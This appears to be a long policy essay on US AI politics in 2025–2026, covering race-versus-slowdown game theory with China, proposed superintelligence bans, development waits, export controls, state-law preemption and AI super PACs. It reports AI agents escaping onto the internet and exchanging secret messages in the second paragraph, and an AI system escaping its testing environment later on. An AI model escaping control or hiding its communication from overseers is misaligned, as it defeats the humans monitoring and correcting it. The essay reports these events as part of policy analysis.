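People who want speed argue that China would not slow down if the United States did. Chinese companies could use an American pause to catch up, and the world would still get powerful AI, but from a country whose voters cannot remove its government. The danger of losing control would also remain, because Chinese engineers could lose control of a model too. Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that decisions made now would determine whether democracies or authoritarian states build these systems. In *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?*, West (2026), who works for the conservative lobbying group Heritage Action, compares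 the contest with the space race. He thinks Americans would have been outraged if General Electric and Boeing had sold the Soviet Union parts designed for Apollo 11.

But people who want restraint think a powerful AI system that escaped its makers could harm everyone, whichever country built it, so finishing first would bring no benefit. If Apollo 11 had exploded, by contrast, nobody in the Soviet Union would have been hurt. Supporters of restraint point to the Hugging Face incident in July. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that in six to twelve months a more capable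 swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet.

Many people in the industry accept both arguments. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI could soon advance faster than anyone can understand or control. It says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

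### Two beliefs that decide the answer

Suppose the United States and China can each race or slow down. The table below gives invented values for each outcome from the American point of view. If nobody loses control of AI, racing alone is best because it brings a lead, and slowing alone is worst. Slowing together is worth slightly less than racing together because new medicines and other benefits arrive later. The last two columns include the risk of losing control, an outcome worth 0 to everyone. For simplicity, this risk is the same whether one country races or both do, and it disappears if both slow down.

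| Choices | Nobody loses control | 10% risk if anyone races | 50% risk if anyone races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both race | 6 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Only the United States races | 8 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Only China races | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |

At a 10 percent risk, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. Even an agreement that both sides were certain to keep would leave the United States slightly worse off, with a payoff of 5 instead of 5.4.

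At a 50 percent risk, the best choice for the United States depends on what China does. If China slows down, the United States should too (worth 5, against 4 for racing). If China races, the United States should race (worth 3, against 1 for slowing down). If *q* is the chance that China keeps an agreement to slow down, slowing down has an expected value of 5*q* + (1 − *q*) and racing has an expected value of 4*q* + 3(1 − *q*). Slowing down is therefore better when *q* is above two-thirds.

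Between about 17 and 37 percent, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. At 25 percent, for example, both prefer slowing together (5) to racing together (4.5), but either would gain by cheating (6). Trust is not enough to prevent that, so each country has to expect that the other would catch it cheating and start racing again.

Some heads of AI companies have said they would support a slowdown if other countries joined. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed down.

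The table may be too pessimistic about slowing down alone. Chinese developers learn from American models, partly through distillation, so American restraint might slow them as well. *America First*, an online essay, suggests that coordination among American laboratories alone could slow the frontier while preserving their lead, but it calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. If slowing down alone left the United States level with China and cut the risk from 50 percent to 20, it would be worth 5 × 0.8, or 4, more than the 3 from both countries racing.

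### Where the four groups stand

Hawks mostly want a lead over China, and export controls to protect it. They can defend this by arguing either that loss of control is unlikely, or that it is a serious risk but Beijing probably wouldn't keep an agreement. Better inspections would answer only the second argument.

Religious conservatives could object to the table because it gives the highest value, 8, to a country that builds the most powerful AI alone and keeps control of it. Someone who believes that people must not hand their God-given responsibilities to a machine might consider that outcome a loss. This may explain why the Reverend Johnnie Moore supports a ban on superintelligence after telling Trump that America had to win the AI race. He may want his country to lead in useful tools but not want anyone to build a superintelligence. A union might object that a national gain does little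 for workers if their employers keep it. But the superintelligence statement that Moore signed leaves open whether a ban should continue if China refuses to join, and so does the version in the March declaration, which the teachers' and actors' unions signed.

Civil libertarians have reason to worry about enforcement. Inspectors at a few enormous data centers mainly monitor companies. But if the law also bans possession of certain models whose weights have already been published, police may have to search private computers for copies.

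Voters agree more about safety than about foreign policy. In a Fox News poll (2026), 80 percent wanted regulation to put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, and 19 percent preferred innovation. Majorities of Democrats (83 percent) and Republicans (77 percent) chose protection, as did 66 percent of voters under 30 and 88 percent of those 65 and over. Beacon Research, a Democratic polling firm, and Shaw & Company Research, a Republican one, surveyed 1,002 registered voters by phone and online on 15–18 May 2026. They drew the sample at random from a national voter file, and the margin of error was 3 points.

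When the pollsters asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, 51 percent said yes and 49 percent said it should act alone, a difference within the margin of error. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, six in ten Republicans favored acting alone, and independents split evenly.

Fox News describes the poll question as one about other countries in general. A voter who wants to work with Britain may still distrust China. Voters who prefer independence may want strict American rules rather than a race, and some might also accept a treaty if it bound China, as most of the worried conservative men in Engagious's dial tests did. The poll shows a party division over cooperation, but it doesn't measure how many voters would want the United States to slow down if China did not.

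### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill that would start with American restraint and seek foreign agreement afterwards. It would ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

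The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet department had written safety rules, and advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, cooperation with allies, and export controls.

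Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) lists a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind among the bill's announced supporters. The engineer, speaking for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon had already joined in opposing data centers. But the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January, according to Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), though Trump could still veto the bill.

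The most damaging criticism is that the bill would ban existing models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and a system with any one of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Sanders and Casar themselves announced that today's models can do both. A person could also commit a crime through recklessness, without intending to break the law.

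The sponsors could reply that models with these traits are the ones they want to stop. That would be consistent, but the bill would then outlaw products that people already use as well as a future technology, and the promised new rules might not make those products legal again. The definition of superintelligence causes a similar problem because a model only has to match human performance across a broad range of tasks to meet it. The sponsors could fix much of this by specifying how much a model must be able to speed up research before it becomes illegal, and by letting the new department approve safe uses of hacking ability, such as finding security flaws so a hospital can repair them.

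Some people who want regulation think the bill goes too far. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he accepts that it may need a pause, even one lasting several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral.

In November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thought it might win some Republican votes. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he referred to the original bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

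### Waiting before AI builds better AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic CEO Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. But he wants a law to slow AI self-improvement by making companies wait before they use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The recommended wait is 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

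Suppose AI makes research twice as fast. In a 90-day wait without any AI, researchers would do only 45 days' worth of work at the faster pace, so they would lose 45 days. If AI made research ten times as fast, they would do nine days' worth and lose 81. In practice they would lose less, because they could keep using older models. But they would lose more time as self-improvement sped up, which is when Amodei most wants a delay. The first case is close to the present. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

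The bill by Sanders and Casar would forbid a company to have a model that can automate research, while Amodei's proposal would let the company keep the model and eventually use it for that purpose. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, lists other restrictions in the proposal, including mandatory tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block both releases and internal training. Amodei would also block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. He argues that extra time would be more useful now than in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous system might behave. Researchers can learn this from current models, so he thinks another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

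Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days, with an exception for safety and security work. It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. Amodei wants everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic's shorter wait suggests that a company can't wait long when its rivals don't have to.

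Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own pace and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A rule that delays everyone could help the leader stay ahead, so Anthropic could benefit from it as the bootleggers in Bruce Yandle's theory benefit from bans on liquor sales. This argument is stronger against voluntary waits than against a law, because Congress could require a longer wait than Anthropic would like. Conservatives have not been enthusiastic either, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

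For someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence, a 90-day wait only postpones it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the best practices that Anthropic holds up as an example "woefully inadequate". The hawks mainly object that the waits would add up. Amodei himself says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. A wait applies to each significantly better model, so several waits in a year could use up much of that lead if Chinese companies did not wait too.

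### Whether export controls can buy time

Export controls might let the United States slow down a little and still stay ahead. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei agreed that China would overtake a country that simply slowed down. He suggested using the controls to build a lead. If America were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe. He added that the plan "may be futile".

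The margin has since turned out to be much smaller. A quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead is six to twelve weeks, roughly the length of one of the waits he now proposes. For the plan to work over several generations of models, controls would have to widen the lead about as fast as the waits shortened it.

Export controls also don't make companies spend the time they gain on safety. West supports controls so that America can "play to win", and a company that feels secure in its lead may use the extra months to train a larger model. Anthropic has argued that the main task for democracies is to avoid squandering their advantage, but the two sides disagree about whether a slowdown would squander it or use it well. Congress could offer both sides a compromise by pairing controls with mandatory waits in one law. Hawks would get restrictions on China, people worried about loss of control would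 get delays at home, and neither would have to rely on the other's promises. Amodei already supports the main chip bills, and Sanders and Casar include export controls in their own plan, so all three camps want them.

Controls may, however, make an agreement with China harder to reach. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief behind them that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins everything. If Chinese officials think the United States wants to keep China behind permanently, they have little reason to admit American inspectors. Washington could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but hawks would then have to decide whether they were willing to trade controls away or wanted them as permanent policy. Some cooperation continues, including steps by the White House, which Amodei welcomed, to set up a hotline with China for reporting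 incidents.

### Evidence that could change minds

The risk of an American slowdown depends largely on whether China is also racing to build superintelligence. The podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026) contrasts an American focus on superintelligence with a Chinese focus on efficient, practical AI for problems such as labor shortages. If that is right, American restraint would be less risky than hawks fear. But a government can emphasise factory robots while its companies pursue something more ambitious. Better evidence would be the share of China's computing power that goes into its largest training runs, and whether Chinese laboratories use their best models to build the next ones. Hawks would have less reason to rush if those laboratories held back, but supporters of a unilateral slowdown would have to reconsider if the laboratories kept closing the gap while American companies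 waited.

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, wrote for friends who want a slowdown for everyday reasons such as job losses, to explain why one country can't easily manage it alone and how two might check on each other. The Toda Peace Institute recommends drawing on decades of arms control to design checks that work between rivals. Chips are hard to count, however. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the computing power smuggled into China was more than five times its lowest. Inspectors who are that uncertain about how many chips a country has cannot rule out a hidden project.

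The United States and China could test verification before relying on it. During an agreed period, each could try to hide large training runs from the other's inspectors. If the inspectors found nearly all of the runs, hawks whose only objection is that China would cheat should become more willing to negotiate. If they missed half, people who favor an agreement should want stronger checks before the United States gives up any of its lead. The trial could also show whether inspectors need the records of everyone who rents computing power. Civil libertarians would be reassured if access to large data centers were enough.

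Evidence about loss of control would affect the other belief. The case for restraint would be stronger if there were more incidents like the one at Hugging Face, particularly at companies that had taken precautions, or if researchers found that alignment methods fail more often as models become more capable. Several generations of stronger models that reliably accepted correction would weaken it.

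## What the alliances have won and lost in law

States wrote most of the country's binding rules on AI while Congress debated China, so the fight over federal preemption of those state laws drew in the most groups. Opponents have so far defeated preemption every time it has come up in Congress, but they have not persuaded Congress to pass strong rules of its own.

### The moratorium and the defence bill

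In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the year's main budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* describes the vote as a rejection of broad preemption.

The vote count exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, had been negotiating a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who feared that her state would lose its protections for musicians and children. When she abandoned the deal, the moratorium no longer had enough votes, and Cruz joined the majority. Senate rules had also hurt the moratorium. A budget bill can pass with a simple majority only if its provisions concern the budget, so supporters had rewritten the moratorium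 as a condition on federal broadband money, which gave states a financial reason to object. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the moratorium, and they probably influenced wavering Republicans more than any church or union did.

Preemption came back on 17 November, when news broke that House Republican leaders might add it to the annual defence bill, and Donald Trump took up the cause the next day (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). He demanded "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The leaders were considering combining preemption with rules on children's safety online, according to *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (Tech Brew, 2025). Such a package might have appealed to religious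 conservatives.

Forty-three faith leaders wrote to Congress on 24 November to oppose the plan. MacKenzie, in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, credits the letter to the Word & Wisdom Coalition. The signers included Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, Mat Staver of the conservative legal group Liberty Counsel, the directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government and nearly twenty rabbis.

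Their argument was mostly about who should set the rules for AI. In the text published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), they wrote that people close to a community often understand its needs best, and that states can test policies the country might later adopt. They warned that a ban on state laws "would not create order. It would create silence", because congregations and local legislators would lose their say over AI in schools, courts and hospitals. The signers also wanted to protect workers from "opaque, exploitative algorithmic decision-making", a complaint labor makes in almost the same words. They would accept a strong federal law if it left states free to act.

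State lawmakers had a more direct interest, since Congress would be taking away their power. Spiegelstuff (2025) quotes their warning that a ban would cut off debate in statehouses and nullify measures on consumer transparency, government procurement and patient protection. A few months later, unions and civil-rights groups gave their reasons in a letter to Congress, reproduced in the Economic Policy Institute's *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*. They wanted federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because a fixed national rule would soon be out of date. The signers included the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the AFL-CIO and two groups concerned with AI safety, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

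Congress passed the defence bill without preemption, which never got a roll-call vote. The alliance can claim more credit for this result than for the July vote. Its members had organised within a week, and Staver and Kim could speak to Republicans who would have ignored a union. But the defence bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Jung argues that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. With most Democrats opposed, a few reluctant Republicans were probably enough to make congressional leaders drop preemption.

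Supporters of preemption had an argument that appeals to hawks. A spokesman for Leading the Future, a political fund financed largely by AI investors, said that differing state rules would "slow us in the race against China", according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. Civil libertarians were divided. A fellow at the Cato Institute raised the concern that a patchwork of rules could disrupt innovation, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) opposed every federal attempt to override the states.

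Industry groups also claimed that preemption would save money. S&P Global (2025) reports a Computer & Communications Industry Association estimate that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion. Much of this would come from taxes on an AI productivity boom, so the estimate depends on how much state rules would hold that boom back. State rules do create a real problem, however, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for everyone.

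### The executive order and the red-state poll

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, threatens state AI laws in two main ways, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right, but a president can still make those laws expensive for states to keep, through lawsuits and lost broadband funding.

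Colorado may be an example of how opponents of preemption can keep a state's right to regulate AI but lose much of the regulation. Its 2024 AI Act set duties for companies whose systems make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably added to the pressure to replace the law, but Polis had doubts about the original when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it in 2025, before Trump's order.

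In July, the Federal Trade Commission went further, voting 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. No court had settled the question by late November.

The White House also directly pressured Republicans in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*. The Institute for Family Studies surveyed both states, along with three other Republican states, Michigan and the country as a whole. Its report *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in the five Republican states were less likely to support a candidate who favoured preemption, and more likely to support one who would protect children from AI.

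For a Republican governor, this is useful evidence that resisting the White House on AI need not lose votes. It is weaker evidence about real elections, because the candidates were imaginary and a Trump endorsement could matter more to these voters than any AI policy. The institute also had a position to defend, and Michael Toscano, who co-wrote the survey, had signed the faith leaders' letter. The survey cannot explain the two defeats of 2025, because it was published after Trump's order. The institute's earlier poll, which found people opposed to putting preemption in the defence bill by three to one, came out early enough to have had some influence.

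### Offers that might divide the opposition

After two defeats, supporters of preemption offered more in return. In March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would override state laws on developers' liability and create no new regulator. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports praise from the technology industry but no consensus in Congress. By the summer the White House was proposing what FeedBagel's *Big Tech's last-ditch push for federal AI preemption before midterm elections* calls "a shotgun marriage between child safety and AI boosters".

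The most serious offer was the Great American AI Act, a draft released on 4 June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It paired audits of the largest developers with a three-year override of state laws on developing models. According to the law firm Mintz, states could still have regulated what happens after a company deploys a model, so most rules on employers' use of AI to manage workers would have stayed in force.

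Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, and Sara Nelson, who leads a flight attendants' union, still gave the draft bill a "hard no", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). They called it a giveaway to the AI industry. A union that cared only about workplace laws had little reason to be so hostile, which suggests that the alliance was a little stronger than an exchange of favours. Or perhaps the two presidents didn't trust courts to read the exceptions as generously as the sponsors did.

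Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". NetChoice, an industry group, attacked the audits as too aggressive. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI supported the audits but wanted states to keep leading. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought that the draft contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that the harm from its preemption outweighed the framework's benefits.

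Obernolte and Trahan responded to some of this on 23 July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' S.B. 315 as the targets. States could keep laws protecting minors, general laws, and rules on how employers and others use AI.

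In exchange, the bill offers a lot to anyone worried about loss of control. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its definition of catastrophic risk would include a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. Licensed outside assessors would review the largest developers' safety measures year-round. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

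Civil libertarians would get some of the protections that were missing from the June 2026 export directive against Anthropic. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the company asked for one. No other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official could still cite another reason, such as espionage.

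The bill's standard of acceptable risk is more troubling. Under it, a developer's safety measures would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A company that expected its model to cure cancer could argue for tolerating a substantial chance of disaster. A religious conservative might reject that calculation altogether.

The bill is politically awkward for the alliance because it protects what churches and unions have won in the states but removes what AI safety groups have won. Whether churches and unions would still fight it is a good test of how much they care about frontier models.

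### Why it is easier to stop a law than to write one

A bill's opponents do not have to agree on an alternative. Roy wanted to protect the states from Washington, Weingarten and Nelson wanted to protect workers from billionaires, and NetChoice wanted to protect companies from auditors. No revision could have satisfied all of them, but each could vote or lobby against the same text. This is the easiest form of what Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, because they only have to agree that the bill should fail. Opponents also need to win at only one of the many points where a bill can fail in Congress.

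A law has to specify details that a joint letter can leave open. The FRONTIER Act had to set a number of operations, a number of deaths, a fine and an official to collect it. Most voters want an off switch for AI, but a law also has to specify who could order its use, and a bill by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security. Immigrant-rights groups that have spent years fighting that department might well prefer to have no switch.

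Bills that require little win agreement more easily. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills, most of them unanimously. One, approved 35 to 0, provides for a national database of AI flaws, but reporting a flaw would be voluntary. None of the ten places heavy obligations on developers.

The alliance was most visible in Washington in September, when Steve Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders both appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" on the 15th. Trahan told the assembly that her bill was only a start. That week Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", and Mike Johnson, the House speaker, said companies could regulate themselves. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found several bipartisan bills but none with enough support to advance. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models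 but would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Blocking a law is easier than passing one, which helped the alliance defeat the moratorium and also helps companies and the White House defeat binding rules. If neither side can pass a law, the states keep their powers and frontier developers still face no federal statutes written for them.

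### Three state laws on frontier models

Illinois's S.B. 315 is the most demanding of the three laws that the FRONTIER Act would displace. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed a set amount of computing power. They must publish a safety framework and update it every year, publish a report before deploying a model, tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and protect whistleblowers. They must also have an independent auditor examine their safety practices every year, which no other state requires.

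The auditor cannot stop a release. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, which is at most 0.6 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. The House passed the bill unanimously on 27 May 2026. Governor J.B. Pritzker received it a month later and said he would sign it. It would take effect on 1 January 2027.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, contains the basic model of published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It generally gives companies 15 days to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, shortly after Trump's order, gives them 72 hours.

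Groups that specialise in technology and economic policy did most of the visible campaigning for SB 53. Its official sponsors were Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, and Anthropic endorsed it. There is little public sign that churches or China hawks pushed for any of the three laws. California's unions put far more effort into rules on dismissal and layoffs. The whistleblower provisions match one of the AFL-CIO's priorities, but the federation also wants workers to bargain over AI, which none of these laws provides for.

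The wider alliance contributed to SB 53 mostly by helping to defeat the proposed federal moratorium, which would have discouraged or blocked state AI laws for a decade. Newsom signed the bill less than three months after the Senate removed the moratorium.

The content of the laws owes more to what governors would accept. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Both could present themselves as acting where Trump would not. AI incidents cannot explain either law, because both came before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Such events may have mattered more elsewhere. Illinois legislators voted a month after the Mythos announcement, and Bullock describes a remarkable shift among officials in Washington. In Office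 of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Erin Houchin, one of the act's Republican sponsors, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that same week.

### Super PACs and the midterms

AI companies and their investors tried to elect a friendlier Congress through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports $79 million in spending across 68 House and Senate seats. The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and preemption, and its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant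 backing from Anthropic.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes about two-fifths of the networks' total primary spending to this race. Despite Public First's larger spending, Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting an industry ally into office.

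Both networks then pulled back as anger grew over data centers and jobs. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent in such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Perhaps the industry's mistake was making its own support a campaign issue.

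Other totals can overstate the AI groups' losses because they include cryptocurrency money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But cryptocurrency groups supplied more than two-thirds of the $250 million, including $64 million in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. Win rates, on the other hand, can overstate a group's influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the largest cryptocurrency network could claim success in 92 percent of its races because it backed candidates who were going to win anyway. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

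The results do not show that voters punished candidates for opposing AI regulation. Most Republicans in close races lost whether they had help from Leading the Future or from Public First, as one would expect in a bad year for their party. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that AI was rarely the main issue. Data centers are a partial exception. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says opposition to them helped shape important races, and on the same day voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Because voters were not choosing a party or candidate in those measures, the results are the best evidence that people will act on a grievance connected to AI, though many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills.

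The election did change the argument over preemption. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan published a summary of her bill that calls for "floor preemption", meaning the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. Unions and civil-rights groups had asked for this, but the proposal is largely a result of the election.

With a floor, somebody also has to decide which law is more protective. For example, if a state made companies publish every result of their bioweapons tests, both the public and terrorists would learn more about the danger.

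### The lawsuit against frontier development

On 12 November Public Citizen, a consumer group that had signed the unions' letter, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to stop further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

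Plaintiffs can sue without a majority in Congress or the agreement of evangelicals and hawks. But they have to persuade a judge that developing a frontier model is an unfair business practice, and California's main law on the subject generally requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. That requirement is hard to meet when the alleged harm is a future extinction. A judge may also hesitate to halt an entire industry when Congress has considered the question and done nothing.

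A suit that reaches discovery could force companies to hand over internal documents about risk, even if the suit later fails. But using executives' warnings as evidence against them gives other executives a reason to keep quiet. Legislators and the public would then know less about dangers that companies usually see first.
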